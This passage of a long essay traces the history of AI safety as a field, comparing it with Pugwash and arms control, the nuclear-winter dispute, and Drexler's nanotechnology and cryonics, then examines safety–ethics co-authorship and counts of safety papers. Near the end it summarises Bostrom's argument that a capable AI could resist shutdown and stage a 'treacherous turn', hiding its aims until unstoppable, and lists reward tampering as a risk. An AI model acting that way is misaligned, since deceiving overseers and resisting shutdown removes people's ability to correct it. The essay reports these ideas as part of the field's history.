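The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year, after further informal meetings. Evangelista found much less evidence of what the Soviet scientists then told their leaders. The leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an agreement with the United States, and they may have concluded that their own defences would not work, so that they would lose little by giving them up. There is therefore good evidence that Pugwash changed scientists' minds, while its effect on the treaty is plausible but unproven.

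### Stability in place of abolition

The new subject also had a different aim from Russell and Einstein's. The ABM Treaty was meant to keep the United States and the Soviet Union safe by leaving each able to destroy the other. An agreement signed the same year froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried, and both countries added warheads. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986.

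Arms controllers had serious reasons to see stable deterrence as the achievable way to make war less likely. Talks on complete disarmament had made no progress for 15 years, partly because nobody could check that countries had disarmed. Twenty hidden warheads would matter very little if two countries had 1,000 each, but could let one dictate to the other if both had promised to have none. Schelling argued in 1962 that a disarmed world might also be dangerous because both sides would race to rearm in any crisis.

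This defence weakens over long periods. If stability brought the chance of nuclear war down to 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war over 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. The 1 percent figure is also invented, but any constant annual risk adds up, so stability makes most sense as a way to gain time for something better.

In October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons at a meeting in Reykjavik, but the talks failed over missile defence. Many Western strategists, whose theory implied that a world without nuclear weapons would be dangerous, were alarmed that the two leaders had come so close. Joseph Rotblat and others in Pugwash kept working on abolition, but most of the university posts and government jobs were in managing deterrence.

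Arms-control experts later helped to get rid of weapons too. Their years of work on technical details had prepared them to act when the politics changed. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, a report funded by the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation helped to persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that Soviet weapons were in danger, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*. The resulting programme paid to dismantle thousands of warheads.

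### Why war planners left out fire

For more than half a century, American planners counted the damage that a nuclear weapon's blast would do but not the damage from the fires it would start. The Stanford researcher Lynn Eden asked why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). Fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima, and it matters more for larger weapons. The distance at which blast knocks down a building grows roughly with the cube root of a weapon's power, while the distance at which heat starts fires in clear air grows roughly with the square root. A 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would flatten about 7 times the area but could set fire to about 20 times the area.

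Eden traced the omission of fire damage to the Second World War, when American air-force officers planned to destroy particular factories with high explosives. They hired engineers who understood blast, and after the war these engineers tested buildings in the Nevada desert and compiled tables of how much pressure each kind could withstand. Nobody built up comparable knowledge of fire. Planners then called fire too unpredictable to include, although blast had become predictable only because the government had studied it for decades. In the 1980s a small group of physicists developed a way to estimate fire damage, but officials dropped the work in the early 1990s.

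Eden thought habit and expertise explained the neglect of fire better than self-interest did, though planners could have had a self-interested motive, since ignoring fire meant they needed more weapons to destroy the same targets. Planners also had a respectable reason to be cautious, because they had to guarantee that a target would be destroyed and rain could spoil a fire. That reason does not apply to estimates of how many people a war would kill, where leaving out fire makes the answer too low.

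### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires that planners had ignored could block enough sunlight to cause twilight at noon. Richard Turco, who worked for a research company in Los Angeles, saw that this would also cool the Earth, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), and coined the term "nuclear winter". He joined the astronomer Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, in a study known by their initials, TTAPS. They found that a large war could lower land temperatures to about −25°C, and that 100 megatons, a small fraction of the arsenals, might have severe effects if used on cities.

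*Science* published the study on 23 December 1983. By then Sagan had written about it in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with millions of readers, and presented it at a conference in Washington. About a hundred scientists had examined the results privately that spring, but most experts heard about them from the press before they could read the paper. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters". In the same article he called for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a number he based on an uncertain estimate of how many would trigger a nuclear winter.

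The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land. It had no winds, seasons or oceans, so it left out the ocean heat that winds carry over the continents. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), Thompson and Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call nuclear autumn. Schneider was the climate scientist who later described the "double ethical bind". He and Thompson thought that the most apocalyptic conclusions were now very improbable but that the danger remained, because a few cold weeks in the growing season can ruin a harvest.

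Critics paid more attention to the first half of that message. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead and grouped it with the "Population Bomb". The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", a remark quoted in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critical blog post. In 1991 Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate of much of Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough, and its effects stayed regional.

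Officials were less dismissive in private. Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer" and stressed how uncertain the science was. But a 1983 internal Livermore study projected that a full-scale war could cool continental land by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive account that Portside (2024) republished. The National Security Archive (2022) collected records including a 1984 Pentagon agency briefing on "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption of food supplies.

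Sagan's publicity probably had mixed effects. It helped prompt large American and international studies, which moderated the TTAPS figures but still found that a major war would be catastrophic for the climate. It also made the temperature forecast seem inseparable from the call for disarmament, so doubts about either counted against both. The end of the Cold War and the shrinking of arsenals probably also contributed to the loss of interest that followed. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) dates nearly two decades of neglect from that period. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) discuss the same decline in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*. According to *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a newsletter summary of their work, they think American security officials are neglecting a plausible catastrophe.

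### Newer models and two official studies

Some of the same scientists returned to the subject in 2007 with modern climate models. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet, though not enough to cause a nuclear winter, and that a war between the United States and Russia could still produce cooling like that of the last Ice Age. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die of hunger after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. This work revived Sagan's argument that even an attacker who suffered no retaliation would destroy its own food supply.

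In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the smoke would reach the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. Alan Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel for a dense city. The quantity in dispute is a product:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that rises high enough.

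If each of these five figures could be half or double the best estimate, the highest possible answer is 4⁵, or 1,024, times the lowest. The errors would partly cancel in practice, but honest, competent researchers could still reach very different results.

Ross, a historian, notes that the two sides divide by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories, which would benefit from larger nuclear forces, mostly doubt it. He complains that the laboratories do not work with the civilian researchers. These are good reasons to examine the laboratories' assumptions closely, but they don't show how much fuel a city contains. Ross acknowledges that the civilian scientists have political aims as well.

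Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Its committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not link the scenarios to particular outcomes, and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its instructions. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than now exist. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

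The advice to move on from outdated arsenals is sound. But the committee gave officials no estimate of how bad a 2,000-warhead war might be, which is probably what they most needed. To address this, the National Academies asked American agencies to organize comparisons like those in climate science, where several groups run their models on identical scenarios. These could at least show whether groups modeling nuclear war disagree about fuel, smoke or weather.

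The United Nations is also preparing a study, its first since 1988. Scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most non-nuclear countries supported in 2017 and every nuclear-armed country has refused to join, recommended it in 2023, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). In December 2024, 144 countries voted for the study, including China and, by UNA-UK's count, eight NATO members. Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and the United States abstained. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the study will cover radiation as well as the climate, farming and the world economy, whereas the American committee had to leave out fallout. The panel of 21 experts, chaired by the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, is due to report in 2027.

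The panel may face Sagan's problem. At its first meeting, in September 2025, it chose Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki doctor who survived the atomic bomb, as a deputy chair. He told reporters that he hoped to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). No study has established that such a war would cause extinction, and governments that voted against the panel could quote his remark as proof that it had reached its conclusion before starting work.

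### The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal

The arms-control experts needed patrons as much as Pugwash had. For years the MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of their work, but in 2021 it decided to leave the field after nearly four decades. Its last grants were to provide about $30 million through 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation was still withdrawing when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the risk of nuclear war rose.

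Foundations together had been spending about $47 million a year on nuclear security, a tiny fraction of what governments spend on the weapons. Their money mattered because it paid for people who did not work for a government or a weapons laboratory. Nuclear policy had been a respectable field for sixty years, but it was still vulnerable when one foundation changed its mind. A university centre with an endowment can survive losing a funder, but a small organization that depends on annual grants may not. Longview Philanthropy, which also supports AI safety, has since started its own nuclear fund under Robichaud.

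### Hinton, Bengio and the physicists' example

AI safety has used eminent insiders in a similar way. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Reporters who had ignored similar warnings from philosophers covered Hinton's. Yoshua Bengio signed open letters and then chaired the international report on AI safety. Like Rabinowitch and Rotblat, Hinton and Bengio were hard to accuse of misunderstanding the technology.

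Hinton and Bengio's prestige does less to settle the debate than the physicists' did, because Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with them, thinks the fear of losing control of AI is misplaced. A minister who wants to ignore the warning can therefore cite an equally famous scientist. Teller and Oppenheimer disagreed bitterly about the hydrogen bomb, but both knew that it could destroy a city, whereas the leading AI researchers disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

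AI scientists have also copied Pugwash directly. Since October 2023 Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have led the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. APLN (2026) reports that Nobel laureates met scientists and policymakers near Rome in July 2026 to discuss both AI and nuclear war. As with Pugwash, it is difficult to show that such meetings changed any government's policy.

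The limits that scientists proposed in the 1960s were also ones that governments could check. Satellites could photograph missile sites and large radars, so each side could see whether the other was keeping the ABM Treaty. To enforce a red line against AI systems that improve themselves, inspectors would have to know what a company is running in its data centres. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to help develop tools for this kind of verification.

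## Excluding a field's founders: nanotechnology and cryonics

The physicists who warned about nuclear weapons lost most of their arguments with governments, but they were still accepted as physicists. Other founders have been excluded from the fields they started. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the two stunted fields in Muehlhauser's study, show how established scientists can exclude founders through boundary work, which means defining what counts as proper science.

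### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, popularized the idea in a 1964 book, and cryonicists froze their first patient in 1967. Half a century later they had preserved only about 250 people.

Muehlhauser thinks cryonicists annoyed scientists in the closest field, cryobiology, which studies how cold affects living things, by speaking dismissively of it and by seeking publicity before they had much research of their own. For example, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle did not publish his technical case for cryonics until 1992, in a journal that did not then use ordinary peer review.

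Muehlhauser's account of how the cryobiologists responded relies on Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who may be biased. According to Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Cryobiologists also denied promotion in their professional societies to colleagues with links to cryonics, or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to keep new ones out. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own.

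Cryobiologists had another reason to keep their distance from cryonics. By 1979 the Cryonics Society of California had let several bodies thaw in a cemetery vault while relatives believed they were still frozen. A scientific society might not want to be associated with that, whatever its members thought about the chances of revival.

### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's fingers

Eric Drexler published a technical paper on building with molecules in 1981, before he wrote for the public. *Engines of Creation*, the popular book that made him known, came out in 1986, six years before his main technical book, *Nanosystems*. Also in 1986, he and Chris Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to discuss how nanotechnology would affect society. According to MIT Technology Review, about 150 people attended its first conference in 1989, and more than half of the talks were on subjects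 such as policy and the theory of computation. In June 1992 Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee (Regis, *It's a small, small world*).

Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would build objects by holding reactive molecules and moving them to exact positions. One proposed step adds carbon to an object:

1. An arm carries a small molecule to a strained bond on the object, and the two join.
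2. The arm twists through 90 degrees, which breaks one of the bonds between the arm and the carbon.
3. The arm pulls away and breaks the remaining bond, leaving the carbon behind.

Computers would direct millions of such steps a second. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything without pollution, and warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, had taken up nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. A reaction involves many atoms at once, and an assembler would need a "finger" to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit, and they would stick to whatever they moved.

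On 1 December 2003, the magazine of the American Chemical Society published an exchange between the two men, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler replied that his designs, like enzymes, had no fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water and cannot make steel or silicon. Drexler said that instead of enzymes, his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart. Smalley thought that only a "very, very short" list of reactions would work that way.

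Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's point about the list was harder to answer. Drexler could cite calculations, but only experiments could establish how many reactions would work.

Smalley ended by describing essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of which took self-copying robots for granted. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. He also believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) found boundary work in the exchange by both men and by the magazine, which turned many uncertainties into two opposed positions.

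### What the national initiative paid for

The exchange came too late to have shaped the field's funding. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, although Muehlhauser writes that President George W. Bush created it in 2003. The National Science Foundation had been running a small programme in the subject since 1991. The law Bush signed in 2003, two days after the magazine's publication date, authorized more money and gave the existing effort a firmer legal basis.

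By then officials defined nanotechnology by size. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* gives the usual definition, the purposeful creation of structures of 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or smaller. A chemist's work on a coating for stain-resistant trousers could count as nanotechnology, and most of the money went to chemistry, materials science and similar work. Drexler, who had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for building with assemblers, now called his goal "molecular manufacturing". In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of narrowing the term to exclude him because they feared that public worry about nanotechnology's dangers would interfere with their grants.

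One episode supports part of that charge. A version of the 2003 bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The final law instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists had already achieved, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them.

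The change had less effect than The New Atlantis feared. In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewing the initiative still examined the kind of manufacturing Drexler had proposed. It concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The committee treated the idea more fairly than Smalley had, but its review did not lead to a large programme.

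Drexler's supporters believe that his vision helped persuade Congress to fund nanotechnology, though he received none of the money. The New Atlantis quotes a Texas congressman who told the House that technology was moving towards "an age of self-replication". A few speeches cannot show why Congress voted for the budget, since companies and universities also lobbied for it. But if his supporters are even partly right, legislators voted for the money because of a popular idea, and it went to scientists who rejected that idea.

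### Was it the exclusion or the idea?

Muehlhauser acknowledges that nanotechnology and cryonics may have grown slowly only because their feasibility is doubtful. He is very uncertain whether publicity and insults made much difference.

The two explanations are hard to separate because either can produce the same history. If assemblers cannot work, nobody will demonstrate one and funders will stay away. But if scientists exclude the people who want to build assemblers, nobody will fund a demonstration, and the lack of one will then seem to justify the exclusion. Fight Aging!'s *Technological Capabilities to Accelerate the Growth of the Cryonics Industry* (2022), by a supporter of cryonics, takes the first view, arguing that a field with no proof of concept will get limited support at best, so advocates should produce one.

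Experiments by researchers who were not excluded from the field would be better evidence. If a well-equipped laboratory with no stake in Drexler's reputation tried 50 of his proposed reactions and only two worked, that would strongly support Smalley, whereas 40 successes would make exclusion look much more important. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who doubted many of Drexler's claims, won public funding to test related proposals on real surfaces. Nobody has since built anything close to an assembler, which is some evidence against feasibility, though the effort has been small compared with what Drexler thought necessary.

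Nadrian Seeman, a chemist at New York University, spent about 20 years learning to build shapes out of DNA while few others worked on the problem. His aim of arranging matter molecule by molecule was fairly close to Drexler's, but he kept producing structures that other chemists could examine, and many groups joined him in the early 2000s. His experience suggests that chemists would accept a strange goal from someone with results. It also shows that a feasible idea can take 20 years to attract many researchers, so a similarly slow start would not have proved Drexler wrong.

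The nearest thing to a proof of concept for cryonics is a rabbit kidney that researchers cooled to a glass-like state, warmed and transplanted successfully. Cryobiologists can work on organ preservation without endorsing cryonics, because preserving a kidney does not require preserving a person's memories.

The two cases also overlap. Peterson appears as a cryonicist in the November–December 2017 issue of *Cryonics* magazine, and Merkle, who used computer models to study assemblers, sat on its editorial board. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle puts the chance of success at 85 percent or more, assuming that the preservation is good, that society does not collapse into a dystopia and that molecular nanotechnology arrives roughly as expected. If nanotechnology had only a 20 percent chance of arriving that way, the chance of success could not exceed 20 percent unless some other technology could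 do the repairs. Scientists who doubted assemblers therefore had a reason to doubt cryonics as well, and Muehlhauser's two examples of bad relations with neighbouring scientists partly involve the same people and the same expectations about nanotechnology.

### The lesson for a funder of AI safety

Muehlhauser, working for Open Philanthropy, had picked his cases partly for their likeness to AI risk, and the resemblance was easy to see in nanotechnology and cryonics. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a best-seller in 2014, before there was much technical work on the subject, and Yudkowsky wrote mostly for readers online. Like Drexler, both worried about a technology that did not exist. The fields also had some people in common. Yudkowsky has long advocated cryonics, and Drexler later worked on AI risk at the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded.

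The obvious advice from these cases is to build up technical work before seeking publicity and to stay on good terms with machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy's spending fits that advice, but it does not seem to have publicly linked any particular grant to it. The timing also makes the influence uncertain, because Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in August 2016 to start a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a leading figure in conventional AI research, before Muehlhauser's study came out in April 2017. The staff may have absorbed the lesson while he was working on the study, or they may have simply thought a famous professor was a good choice.

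AI safety's founders were not excluded as Drexler was, although they remain somewhat distant from universities. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine-learning researchers a way to work on accidents without joining Yudkowsky's online community or accepting its forecasts. As other people took up the words "safety" and "alignment", Yudkowsky suggested, half as a joke, that his own concern needed the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", much as Drexler had retreated to "molecular manufacturing". But Drexler's best-known opponent was a Nobel laureate, while Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, shares much of Yudkowsky's worry. Chemists could also dismiss assemblers for decades because nobody built one, whereas AI systems kept improving.

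### The separation of AI safety from AI ethics

AI safety has had worse relations with AI ethics, the study of discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms, mostly from systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a complaint on each side. Ethics researchers object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. To an engineer, calls for justice can be too vague to turn into changes to a model.

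Some of the language in the debate over AI safety has been as dismissive as any in the nanotechnology dispute. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". From the other side, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that AI safety's intellectual roots lie partly in eugenics.

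Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation using co-authorship. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, kept the 4,564 people who had written at least two, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 percent of links joined people on the same side.

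The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors alone and 68.2 percent for ethics authors alone. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the sides lowers each side's figure but counts only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. The preference for the same side is strong, since about 83 of the 100 links stay within a side, compared with about 51 if people had kept the same number of links but chosen partners without regard to side.

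This calculation does not account for people who do both. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the authors in the network as "mixed", and their description of the method does not make clear whether they assigned these authors to the nearer side or left them out. If they left them out, the 83 percent covers only people who had already chosen a side. But a single ethics keyword in one paper could make a safety author "mixed", so the label may exaggerate how many people work on both.

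They also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of links.

| Pair of authors | Within 3 links | Within 5 links | Within 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Within five links, 16.9 percent of mixed pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent if labels were assigned at random. The gap is real, but pairs of ethics authors were even harder to connect. Within seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for the two sides could have been due to chance.

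Roytburg and Miller's evidence for a fragile connection between safety and ethics researchers is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between the two groups, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one probably would even if safety and ethics researchers got on perfectly.

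The study also lacks a comparison with other pairs of specialities. Researchers in computer vision and language processing presumably also write mostly with colleagues in their own field, without any quarrel between the two fields. Co-authorship also doesn't capture people who read and cite each other's work without writing together, and the choice of conferences leaves out the forum posts and preprints that much of AI safety's early community used to communicate.

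*Whose Safety?* compares what the two groups study, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years and a narrower definition of safety that excludes general work on reliability. Only 63 of its 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. But about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the general AI conferences, where nearly all the safety papers were, so the two groups often attend the same meetings. About 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, which usually classify social bias as ethics.

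To avoid depending on those labels, the researchers looked separately at the 254 papers that focused on race and found that only 3 described the harm in the language of safety. They attribute this to a long history of treating white, Western people as the model for all humanity. The counts fit that explanation but do not test it, since ordinary specialization could produce much the same pattern.

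Some of the 254 papers nevertheless concern tools that safety researchers use. Several papers found that filters for toxic language treat African American English unfairly, and one found harm from alignment training. Their abstracts framed these results as ethical problems. None of the 91 safety papers that evaluated harm and trustworthiness made race a main subject, so an engineer who read only those would be unlikely to learn that a filter was wrongly blocking people.

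## What happened to AI safety's priorities as it gained standing

The main machine-learning conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. In 2014 hardly anyone there worked on the concern that the field began with, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out at length that year in *Superintelligence*. He argued that almost any goal would give a machine far more capable than people reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. The machine might also behave well while it was weak and reveal its real aims only when nobody could stop it, which he called a treacherous turn. Passing a test would then prove little, so people had to work out how to control such a machine before they built one.

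### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought people who shared Bostrom's worry together with people who ran AI research. The organizing committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google research director Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), journalists could not attend, and nobody could repeat a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. These rules let academics take unusual ideas seriously without being quoted in the press.

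The programme had four themes: the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. The organizers left the question of whether machines would have goals until the intelligence-explosion session late on Sunday afternoon, where Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The programme included the field's founding worry, but people could discuss the other themes without accepting it.

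The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories wanted research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its four paragraphs do not use the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence", and the closest phrase is "potential pitfalls".

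Other choices also made the letter easy to sign. It opened with the discipline's successes and described the new work as an expansion of AI, not a correction. It cited a 2008–09 panel held by AAAI, the AI researchers' professional association, as a precedent within the discipline. Its signatories asked for more research, some of which they might do themselves, whereas signatories of the 2023 letter asked companies for a pause.

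More than 70 people had signed the open letter by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AAAI's magazine reprint of *Research Priorities* (2015) put the number at nearly 7,000. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed the same text as Yann LeCun, who does not share their worry. A signature showed support for more research on making AI work properly, but it was weak evidence of anything else.

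Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the attached list of topics, which they later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The short-term topics included jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, and ways to verify that a program meets its specification. A separate long-term section covered much more capable systems. Researchers who thought superintelligence was far-fetched could work on the short-term topics and ignore the rest.

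On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for grants. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Their letter had not used the phrase "AI safety". Within two weeks the movement had eminent supporters, a meeting place and money, which Frickel and Gross think a movement needs.

Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy (CSER, 2015). The institute chose 37 projects, with extra funds from Open Philanthropy. One was a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. About $1.5 million went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre to study machines smarter than people. Bostrom's subject therefore got a large grant, but most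 of the programme's money went to other subjects.

Researchers' stated opinions seem to have moved in the same direction. In a 2016 survey, 47 percent of machine-learning researchers thought AI safety should have higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the share was significantly higher in a later survey, but cautions that the two surveys may have defined safety differently.

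### Counting papers and people

The same problem affects any count of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, defines the field broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions, including work on explaining a system's decisions, reducing bias and handling corrupted data. It usually leaves out research agendas and papers that mainly restate a problem, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not qualify.

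On this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles published in English between 2018 and 2023, with output growing 312 percent over the period. These articles made up only about 2 percent of AI research, which was also growing fast.

ETO's newer figures imply that safety articles make up roughly 3 percent of AI research, or a little less. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. ETO had improved its data in the meantime, so the safety share may not really have risen.

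A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, uses a narrower definition. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put papers on fairness and on general reliability in classes separate from AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
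|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The count leaves out preprints and forum posts, and the model will have misjudged some borderline papers, but mislabelling could hardly turn 9 papers into 999.

The number of people who work full time on the field's original concern has grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time posts at organizations that focus on the safety of human-level AI or contribute significantly to it. Technical posts rose from 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and posts in areas such as policy and advocacy rose from 100 to about 500. A reader objected that dozens of organizations were missing. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI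 safety*, the person who made the estimates also suspects that the number of university researchers has grown faster than the number at the listed organizations.

The number of technical jobs doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Most of the new papers must therefore have come from people outside these organizations, unless their staff began writing several times as much. The LessWrong count also checked the papers for links to known safety organizations and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but in only 150 of the 954 that could be checked from 2026. Open Philanthropy, by far the most common philanthropic funder, is acknowledged in 120 papers, about 5 percent of the total, so it paid for only a small part of the growth.

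Companies give safety more weight than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative-AI papers from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Papers on safety and reliability made up 20 percent of the companies' output (255 of 1,272) and 14 percent of the universities' (438 of 3,140). The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and did much less research on what happens after release.

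### What the papers study

The broadest review of the field's problems is by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers that they found through 11 influential ones, and after screening had 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. From most to least common, the types were:

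1. noisy data and outliers
2. lack of monitoring, including systems that nobody can interpret
3. wrongly specified systems
4. lack of control over a system's goals
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as a system that tampers with its own reward

The few papers that dealt directly with existential risk were in the last group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering, and that people who define it as preventing human extinction put off researchers who could help.

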